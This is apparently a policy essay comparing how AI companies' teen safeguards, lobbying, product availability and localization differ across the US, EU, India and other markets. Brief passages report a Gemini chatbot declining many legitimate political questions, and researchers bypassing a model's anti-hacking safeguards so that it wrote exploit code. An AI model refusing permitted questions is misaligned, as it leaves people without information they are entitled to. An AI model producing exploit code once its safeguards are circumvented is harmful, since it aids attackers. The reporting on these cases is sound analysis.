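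On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which combines the stricter version with study tools, break reminders and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. The chatbot must not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI had asked European lawmakers for similar limits in May, and then applied its own limits in all markets. This is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because OpenAI's American and Japanese plans already contained the rule against acting as a best friend.

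MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that the rollout was global from the first day, except that Australia would not have the full version until 8 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* says the rest of the world should have it within two weeks.

Age prediction has probably reached the EU, or at least Italy. The November help page doesn't exclude any European country, and it includes special rules for Italians, whom Persona may ask for both a selfie and an identity document. OpenAI also exempts Italians who verify their age from age prediction, an exemption they would not need if the system did not operate in Italy. However, OpenAI does not seem to have announced a start date for the EU, and it offers both age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens only to "eligible" accounts,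 without listing the eligible countries.

| Market | Age prediction | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| US | Rollout from January 2026 | Rollout from 18 August 2026 |
| India | Same rollout; OpenAI announced no exception | Same |
| Japan | Same rollout; OpenAI announced no exception | Same |
| EU | Promised within weeks in January; not yet there in May; probably running in at least Italy by November | Same; OpenAI announced no exception |
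| Australia | Same rollout as the US; OpenAI announced no exception | Full version due on 8 September 2026 |

OpenAI's products therefore differ less by region than its plans do. The only gap that clearly affected teenagers was the late arrival of age prediction in the EU, which was unrelated to the lines OpenAI rewrote for Europe.

### The shared phone in India

The Indian plan contains the most specific local fact in any of the four. OpenAI cites a RATI Foundation report that found 62% of Indian teenagers use shared devices. According to the trade magazine Creative Brands, OpenAI adds that most safety tools assume an English-speaking user with a private device. This looks like the start of good localization, since OpenAI gives a checkable fact about Indian families and explains why ordinary safeguards would fail them.

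OpenAI builds protections for teenagers into ChatGPT rather than relying on phone settings. These protections depend on the account, so they work only if the teenager has one and uses it.

| How the family uses the phone | Age prediction | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has an account and signs out after use | Works on the teenager's own habits | Work as intended |
| The teenager has an account, but a parent's stays signed in | Misses what the teenager does in the parent's account | Quiet hours and alerts miss it too |
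| Everyone uses one account | Gives one age to several people | Cannot work, because the teenager has no account to link |
| Nobody signs in | Has no account history to use, so ChatGPT applies the stricter version | Cannot work |

An account shared by a family is the hardest case. Suppose two parents write 90 of its 100 messages a week and their daughter writes ten. The system will probably classify the account as an adult's, so she will get the adult version of ChatGPT. If it classifies the account as a minor's, ChatGPT becomes stricter for the parents as well, and one of them may send Persona a selfie to remove the restrictions. OpenAI then stops predicting the age of that account, so the daughter will get the adult version from then on.

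Sharing can also weaken the protections on a teenager's existing account. Age predictions change over time, and a mother who often borrows her son's account for work could make its user seem older. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* warns that an account can lose its teen protections and its link to a parent once ChatGPT identifies the holder as an adult. The family can turn some of the protections back on, but only if someone notices they are gone.

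Linking accounts has other weaknesses on a shared phone. If the parent's account is open on it, the teenager may be the first to see an alert about their own distress, and may be able to change the settings. Family members can also read all of the teenager's conversations if the teenager is still signed in, although Outlook Business' *OpenAI launches Open Dialogues initiative to address AI youth safety in India* reports OpenAI's assurance that parental controls do not give parents routine access to them.

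A teenager on a family account gets only the safeguards that ChatGPT gives users of any age. OpenAI's Japanese text lists these as reminders to take breaks, directions to real-world help for people who express suicidal intent, monitoring for abuse, and blocks on sexual images of children. These safeguards address some of the worst cases, but they do not include the limits on dieting advice, violent role-play or dangerous challenges.

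OpenAI has since made it a little easier to share a phone. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* for 30 October 2026, its phone apps can hold two accounts with separate settings. This helps a mother and son with one phone, as long as the son does not switch to his mother's account. A family of five would still need to sign in and out. Separate profiles with PINs, like those on video streaming services, would suit such families better. OpenAI has also run workshops for parents in Indian cities, which may do more than a new setting to persuade families to use separate accounts.

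It is uncertain how many Indian teenagers OpenAI's protections miss, because some of the 62% who use shared devices presumably have their own ChatGPT accounts or a second phone to themselves. OpenAI could estimate the number by surveying Indian families about whether their teenagers share an account.

Indian commentators noticed these difficulties early. The report that Infinity Compliance reposted asked whether cultural and regional differences might make age estimation less accurate, and noted that people who speak different languages may share a device. After the August launch, the Indian Express listed hurdles for ChatGPT for Teens in India. SuperKalam's *The many hurdles ChatGPT for Teens safeguards could run into*, a summary for exam students, includes shared devices and the variety of Indian users among these hurdles. An email invitation may also not meet the requirement for verifiable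 parental consent that takes effect in India in May 2027, because an older cousin could accept it instead of a parent.

Families share phones in many poorer countries, and plenty of American and European children use a parent's tablet, so the Indian news report is surely wrong to call shared devices a trait "unique to India". OpenAI tailored its description of the risk to India and does not mention shared devices in the Japanese or European text, but it offers Indian parents the same email links, blackout hours and alerts as parents in Japan.

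## What companies ask of each government

OpenAI's European plan for teenagers was partly a request to lawmakers. AI companies often make such requests, in consultation responses, letters, testimony and private meetings. A company that gives people only the legal minimum may have helped set that minimum, so its requests matter when judging whether following the law is an adequate excuse.

The evidence of what companies ask is much better for some governments than for others. The White House published the responses to its 2025 consultation on AI, and the EU keeps a public register of lobbyists. India has no such register, and its IT ministry promised to keep responses confidential when it consulted on the rules for children's data in January 2025.

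### Requests to Washington, Brussels and New Delhi

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's priorities. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

In its response of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single office overseen by the Commerce Department. In return, participating companies would get protection from liability and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lawyers call this federal override preemption. OpenAI's example of a rule to override was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed.

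OpenAI also warned of "regulatory arbitrage", but it used the term to mean that China would gain if American states burdened American companies. Under that definition, the harm falls on the companies rather than their users.

Anthropic (2025) had responded a week earlier. According to its own summary, its first recommendation was that government agencies develop the staff, facilities and methods to test American and foreign models for national security risks. After the administration published the plan in July, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that the country still needed transparency standards for AI development.

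ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025) reported that Google's response was largely similar to OpenAI's. Google also argued that developers should not be liable for misuse they cannot see or control, and that broad disclosure rules could expose trade secrets. In 2025, Meta too wanted federal law to override state AI rules, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

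In Brussels, several of these companies had already tried to narrow the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI lobbied in 2023 against strict duties for models such as GPT-4 that had not been adapted for specific uses. Google DeepMind opposed classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk", and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. The institute lists no position on the Act for Anthropic. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of the high-risk label.

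The companies were similarly divided over the Code of Practice in July 2025. Anthropic praised it for advancing transparency and accountability. Google signed but objected to requirements that could expose trade secrets, having raised a similar concern with the White House. Meta refused to sign.

In June 2025, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus later delayed only the Act's high-risk rules.

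India consulted on its AI governance guidelines in January 2025 and on its synthetic media rules that October. The draft media rules required a label covering at least a tenth of an image. Industry groups objected, and the final rules require only that the label be prominent. Outsiders can't see how hard any one AI company pushed for the change.

### OpenAI changed its position on mandatory testing

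OpenAI has told different governments different things about whether the law should require companies to have their models tested.

| Date | Audience | What OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US Senate | Altman called for federal licences and outside audits |
| 2023 | EU officials | OpenAI opposed strict duties for general models not adapted to specific uses |
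| August 2024 | California | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, including its third-party evaluations |
| March 2025 | White House | OpenAI proposed voluntary testing and an override of state rules |
| May 2025 | US Senate | Altman said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" |
| July 2025 | EU | OpenAI agreed to sign the Code, which calls for outside evaluators |
| First half of 2026 | Illinois | OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which requires third-party evaluation |
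| June 2026 | US Congress | OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator that could not block a release |

The 2023 contrast is the hardest to explain as a change of mind, because Altman and OpenAI took the two positions at about the same time. OpenAI could argue that the positions were consistent, since Altman wanted licences only for models above some level of capability, while a high-risk label in the EU could have covered much weaker ones. But GPT-4 was then among the most capable models in the world. A licence for stronger future models would have had little effect on OpenAI that year, whereas strict European duties would have affected a product it was already selling.

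The later positions may depend as much on the date as on the audience. In March 2025 OpenAI was writing to an administration that wanted less regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate since then. OpenAI may have come to favour mandatory testing, or it may have backed an Illinois bill that it expected to pass anyway.

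OpenAI also changed how it used European law in its arguments. In March 2025 it complained to the White House about state laws "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI". That August, after agreeing to sign the EU's Code, it urged Newsom to align California with "federal and global safety guidelines". It suggested that the state treat companies as compliant if they had signed the Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. This is a kind of Brussels effect, since OpenAI wanted its European compliance to count in California, but OpenAI's aim was to avoid extra state requirements.

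### OpenAI kept its position on copyright

OpenAI has been much more consistent on copyright. It wants to train models on publicly available copyrighted work without needing permission, and it has defended this position in every country where the question has come up.

OpenAI told the White House that training on copyrighted material was fair use under American law, and that the race with China would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use all the data and American companies could not. In the same document, it criticized the EU for letting rights holders opt out of data mining and the UK for considering a similar opt-out. It told the British government in 2025 that it preferred a broad copyright exception over an opt-out. In India, where the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, the company defended its training as fair use and disputed the court's jurisdiction.

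OpenAI is firmer on copyright than on testing, perhaps because it already tests its models, while complying with one country's copyright rules could mean training a separate model for that market at high cost.

OpenAI also asked the US government to work to prevent "less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes" on American AI companies. If the government succeeded, other countries' copyright laws would depend partly on American trade pressure. OpenAI nevertheless signed the copyright chapter of the EU's Code, so it may follow rules it opposes.

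In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI companies train on copyrighted work but require them to pay royalties. Nasscom, an industry body whose members include Google, dissented and asked for an exception for data mining.

### Positions on state laws

The Future of Life Institute's policy-engagement indicator tracks how companies engage with AI safety laws through public statements, consultation responses, testimony and trade association membership. The table combines the institute's 2025 and 2026 findings. The institute lists no position on New York's RAISE Act for Anthropic or OpenAI, but both companies welcomed the act when Governor Hochul signed it.

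| Company | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsed | Welcomed at signing | Endorsed | Opposed in 2025; conditional in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Welcomed at signing | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Favoured federal rules |
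| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

"No public stance" can be misleading. While legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI sent its letter asking California not to add requirements of its own, though it did not formally oppose the bill. A trade group's opposition is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own letter. TechNet, which represents Google among many others, argued that SB 53 was too broad and that the disclosures it required could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. Google had made the point about trade secrets itself, so TechNet's position was probably close to Google's in this case.

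Anthropic has supported more of these laws than its rivals, usually with reservations. In August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", after amendments that Anthropic had helped shape. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quotes Amodei's caveat that the company was not certain of this. In 2025 he opposed a plan in Congress to freeze state AI laws for ten years. He suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that a later federal standard would replace, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

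On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred federal rules to a "patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It also acknowledged that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did. The endorsement could still be sincere, but the bill would require little new of Anthropic while making it harder for rivals to gain an advantage by disclosing less.

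### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for regulating the most powerful models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company asked for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. Developers would also have to test their models, submit to independent evaluation and publish regular risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic opposed any override of state law unless Congress passed a federal law "at least as strong" as this framework.

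Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and encouraged other governments to tailor it to their "capacity and authority". A country with few technical staff could adapt it well by relying on another country's evaluators, but protection could be weaker if that country asks companies for less.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the June framework and called its contents "sensible policies", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was much more cautious about blocking dangerous models than the framework had sounded.

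*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

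The figures in Anthropic's draft match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for. The draft instead uses them to limit when the government may step in.

Suppose evaluators conclude that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to. Under the draft, the developer could argue in court that no attack was imminent, and the model would stay on the market unless the judge disagreed. In the EU, the Commission could order corrective measures itself, and a developer that objected would have to challenge the order in court. Anthropic already operates under that system in Europe.

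Critics of Anthropic's bill compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published as a draft in June and introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that both bills require outside evaluators and override state frontier laws, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

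Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. This conflicts with Anthropic's statement to California a year earlier that regulators should be able "to update rules as needed". California was about to regulate Anthropic lightly when the company called for flexible rules there, whereas the federal government had just forced it to withdraw two models when it sought rigid federal ones.

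That experience probably explains much of the draft. A company that has faced a sudden export-control order has good reason to want a judge involved, and its customers might too. But the draft would give the same protection to every developer, including careless ones. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

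Anthropic's head of federal affairs soon conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative text, but that the team had gone beyond its task and he had not read the result, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

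Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). Amodei also supports mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors. These positions come from five principles for legislation Amodei published a week earlier, which Stanton (2026) covered in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. They are stricter but much less detailed than the October text, whose details caused the trouble.

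### Is one national standard better than a patchwork?

Companies that want federal law to override state laws usually argue that one national standard would be better than fifty state ones. OpenAI told the White House that states had introduced 781 AI bills by early March 2025. A small company cannot follow that many proposals, and a model released in one state is also available in the others.

However, most state bills never become law, and the frontier laws that have passed are similar. A developer that always reports incidents by New York's shorter deadline also meets California's. An evaluation done for Illinois covers the same model that people use in the other two states. Some paperwork is still duplicated and the definitions differ slightly, but these laws do not impose conflicting requirements on a large lab. OpenAI itself supported SB 315 as part of a "common baseline" among states.

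How well a national standard protects people also depends on what it requires. If Congress had adopted OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, a participating lab would have faced no state rules on frontier security and no binding federal rules in their place. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint was more substantial, but the evaluator it proposed could not block a deployment, as the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. The White House accord that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted, which suggests what Meta would accept nationally, has no regulator or penalties. Anthropic's June framework would protect people better than these proposals, but its October draft would not.

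Even a fairly strong federal law could reduce protection by overriding state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft took many of its safety provisions from state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrides state laws.

Europe is another test of the patchwork argument, because the AI Act sets a single standard for 27 countries. OpenAI, Google and Meta still lobbied to narrow it. A company can consistently want rules that are both uniform and light, but this lobbying suggests that the companies object to strict rules as well as to having many sets of them.

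### Lobbying money and private contact

US law requires companies to report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million. In the EU's register, Meta declared about €10 million a year as of late 2025 and Google about €4.5 million. These totals include lobbying on privacy, competition and other issues, so they overstate how much Meta and Google spend on AI lobbying compared with companies that sell little besides AI.

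Election spending now far exceeds the AI labs' lobbying budgets. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It had raised more than $125 million by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and it opposes "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any super PAC. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

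The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 a year after its chief executive asked for licences in 2023. The evidence for Google relies partly on trade groups. For xAI, the policy indicator records only Musk's support for SB 1047 and is otherwise blank, so the finding must depend on the company's commercial conduct.

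The institute also takes part in these debates by campaigning for stricter laws. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven experts on its grading panel, founded Encode, whose general counsel was among the sharpest critics of Anthropic's draft bill. This involvement affects the index's grades more than the individual positions it reports, most of which are easy to check against public statements.

Trade associations make it harder to tell which companies want what from each government. CCIA opposed SB 315 in Illinois and asked the EU for a pause, and Google and Meta could benefit from both campaigns without signing either. The Frontier Model Forum, which several leading labs fund, responded to the White House's 2025 consultation, as did its members separately.

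Private contact leaves even less of a record. Model providers had their own workshops with the independent experts who were drafting the EU's Code. Anthropic gave its draft bill to congressional offices in confidence. If the bill hadn't leaked, the public would have known only about the June framework, in which Anthropic asked for stronger government powers.

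## Products and features that differ by country

Help pages, licences and release notes describe what users get, which pledges and lobbying letters rarely do. They show four main kinds of difference between countries: a company may withhold or delay a product, give people in one region extra rights, change a chatbot's answers to suit local politics, or cut off access because a government has ordered it to.

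### Products that reach Europe late

OpenAI has repeatedly launched ChatGPT features without making them available in Europe. In April 2024 it extended ChatGPT's memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next, to more paying subscribers, but not in Europe or South Korea, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT Plus expands memory feature, excludes Europe and Korea* (2024). In June 2026 it launched Record & Replay, which lets a user demonstrate a task on a Mac once and have OpenAI's software repeat it. The first release excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

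Computer History followed in August. It records a user's activity in selected apps and websites so that ChatGPT can refer to it later. OpenAI (2026) announced that the feature was not available in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK or Switzerland, and gave no launch date for those countries.

All three features store a lot of personal information, so data protection law is the most likely reason for the gaps. Tech Newsday guessed the same about memory. The list of excluded countries supports this guess. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Markets Act, the competition law for the largest platforms, applies in the UK or Switzerland, but both countries have data protection laws similar to the EU's. South Korea's is also strict.

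Some gaps are not specific to Europe. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's Finances feature to free users in October 2026, but only in the US, according to *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of its release notes. Because the feature connects to people's bank accounts, OpenAI has to link up with each country's banks, and it would probably have started at home whatever the law required.

Competition law explains at least one well-known delay. In June 2024 Apple cited the Digital Markets Act as its reason for holding back Apple Intelligence from iPhones in the EU, where the features arrived in spring 2025. Europeans could use many of the same features months earlier on Macs, because the Act's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. Apple is therefore very unlikely to have thought the features unsafe for Europeans.

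Meta's AI assistant had one of the longest delays. Meta launched it in the US in 2023 and in 41 European countries in March 2025. Europeans at first got only a chat function in six languages. Meta blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system" in *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The underlying dispute was about privacy. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. According to McKay's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, Meta used no EU user data to train the version it eventually launched.

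### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta has also excluded the EU through the licences for Llama, a family of models that developers can download and build on. In July 2024 it said it would withhold an upcoming multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, from the EU. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson who blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

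The terms for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, deny rights to its multimodal models to anyone domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB still allows people in the EU to use products that contain the models. Under the rules in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a start-up based in Berlin cannot build an app on Llama 4, but one based in Boston can build the same app, sell it in Berlin, and have developers in an EU office write it.

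Meta would not have allowed this if it thought the model too dangerous for Europeans. It was more likely trying to limit its own legal risk, though it has been vague about which law worried it. Reports in 2024 pointed to privacy law and Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training. By 2025 Meta was citing "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder. Privacy law alone cannot explain the clause, which excludes the EU but not the UK, even though their privacy rules are much the same. The AI Act, or the way EU regulators were applying privacy law, is a better explanation.

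Meta has since released a multimodal model that Europeans can build on. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that the model came out on 10 August under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no territorial limits. Meta's FAQ still lists the Llama exclusions, but they matter less now that European developers have a newer alternative.

But Muse Glimmer is fairly small. Meta plans to publish the weights of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, and has not decided whether to do the same for version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Meta therefore has more reason to exclude the EU from its largest models than from Muse Glimmer.

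### Why a delay is weak evidence about safety

A company that delays a product in Europe may spend the extra months on legal paperwork and then release exactly the same product. A delay therefore doesn't show that Europeans get safer products or that everyone else is testing unsafe ones.

People who wait for a feature avoid its risks, but they also miss any protection it brings. EU teenagers who had lied about their age, for example, went without age prediction for months. People who wait can also get a safer version even if no law requires one. If a feature launches in the US in January with a flaw that the company fixes in March, Europeans who get it in April never encounter the flaw, though Americans have the fixed version by then too.

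Companies' explanations for delays also warrant some caution. Meta was campaigning against EU rules while it blamed them for its late launches, and the delays helped it argue that regulation deprives Europeans of new technology. Its explanation had some basis, since the Irish regulator had intervened, but a company in this position has little reason to mention any commercial or technical causes.

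Comparing the versions once both are available is more informative. For example, OpenAI eventually brought ChatGPT's memory to Europe with a small change.

### Privacy choices that only some users get

In June 2025 OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a version of memory that draws on their recent conversations. In most of the world, it switched on automatically for anyone who already had the older memory feature on. In the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, users first saw a prompt with the option to activate it, according to The Decoder (2025).

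This looks like small-scale regulatory arbitrage. A woman in Delhi who has told ChatGPT about her divorce has as much reason as a woman in Paris to want a say in what it remembers. OpenAI had already built the prompt, so showing it to users in India would have taken little extra work, though some might have declined. The harm is limited because users everywhere can turn memory off or use temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not remember.

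The best-known case of a regulator winning new rights from an AI company is Italy's in 2023. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after making several changes, which did not all apply in the same places.

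| Change in April 2023 | Who got it |
|---|---|
| Existing users confirm that they are 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent | Italy |
| A form for objecting to the use of one's personal data in training | Europe, including people who don't use ChatGPT |
| A switch to keep one's chats out of training | All users worldwide |

The worldwide switch resembles a Brussels effect, but OpenAI said at the time that it had been working on it for months, so the Garante may only have sped it up.

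The switch covers what a person types into ChatGPT, while the form also covers information about people that OpenAI collected from the web, such as an old news story or a forum post. The form is based on a right to object under EU law, which a regulator can enforce. People in India can use the switch but have no equivalent legal right over the web data. India's data protection law will only partly fill this gap when its main duties start in 2027, because it exempts personal data that people have made public themselves.

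Meta made a similar distinction two years later. When it began training AI on the public posts of adults in the EU in May 2025, it notified them and offered a form for objecting. It had been training on Americans' public posts without offering them one. Americans' posts are just as personal as Europeans', and Meta had already built the form, so here too the difference reflects the law rather than the risk.

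### Gemini and the Indian election

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. It gave more guarded answers when asked the same about Donald Trump and Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, wrote that the answer about Modi broke the country's IT rules and parts of its criminal law. Google said it had quickly addressed the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

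About a week later, on 1 March, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, and to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024, *India’s Advance on AI Regulation*). The ministry demanded immediate compliance. After sharp criticism from entrepreneurs and lawyers, it replaced the advisory on 15 March with a version that dropped the need for permission but still asked companies to label unreliable models. The replacement was still in force as of November 2024.

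The timing suggests that Gemini's answer helped prompt the advisory, but it was probably not the only cause. The government had been worried about deepfakes for months, and one official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory reflected another agency's influence and was not the ministry's own idea.

On 12 March, between the two advisories, Google announced that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer in India, where voting began on 19 April. Gemini suggested that users who asked about parties or candidates try Google Search instead. Google had already announced limits on election questions in December 2023, before the question about Modi, and it applied them in the US as well, though the restriction in India may have been partly a concession to an angry government. In early 2025 Gemini was still declining many political questions.

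Whether such limits protect people depends on the question. A voter who asks for the election date is better off with a search result than with a wrong answer. But when a voter asks why critics call a leader authoritarian, the leader's supporters stand to gain more than the voter does if the chatbot won't give a quick summary of the argument.

### OpenAI's rules for national versions of ChatGPT

Governments increasingly ask for AI that fits their own laws and culture. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out the company's policy on such requests. It applies to OpenAI for Countries, a programme with a first-phase target of ten national or regional projects. One pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

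The policy has two levels. The first consists of the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which apply to every deployment, including government ones. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as mass surveillance, persecution or weapons of mass destruction, and will not let anyone use them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they interact with AI.

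The second level covers OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in that response what kind of information is missing and why. It must also mark anything OpenAI has added.

These notices would make censorship much easier to see. Without one, a student who gets a bland answer about a protest cannot tell whether the model lacks the details or someone has removed them. Researchers could also count the notices in each country. But OpenAI also promises easy access to "safety-critical information", and the policy does not explain what happens if a local law forbids some of it. For example, a country that bans material about homosexuality might object to advice on HIV prevention for gay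 men, and someone who needs that advice would still lack it after seeing a notice.

On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported on a more difficult request, for a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. OpenAI was working on it with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the brother of the UAE's president. The chatbot would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

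In ChatGPT, a built-in political line would break OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts. A version for government staff, such as the one in the UAE project, might not be covered by that rule, because OpenAI made the promise only for products it provides directly to consumers. OpenAI's red lines would still apply, but they concern extreme harms such as persecution and mass manipulation, and a chatbot could favour the monarchy in answers to civil servants without crossing them.

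Albergotti also reports that OpenAI will keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adjusting it where Emirati law prohibits content and telling users when that happens. Residents could then still use a version covered by OpenAI's stricter promises. OpenAI planned to make the government version by further training an existing model because building a new one would cost too much. OpenAI and G42 do not appear to have announced a launch.

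OpenAI lets business customers have their ChatGPT requests processed in the UAE. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists technical restrictions for these customers, such as the lack of improved memory, but none on political content.

### The US export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign staff, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

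Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a probable misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified some software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The order covered neither of those two models. Anthropic had an interest in this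 result, but if it is right, the order did little to stop foreign hackers, who could get the same help from other models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

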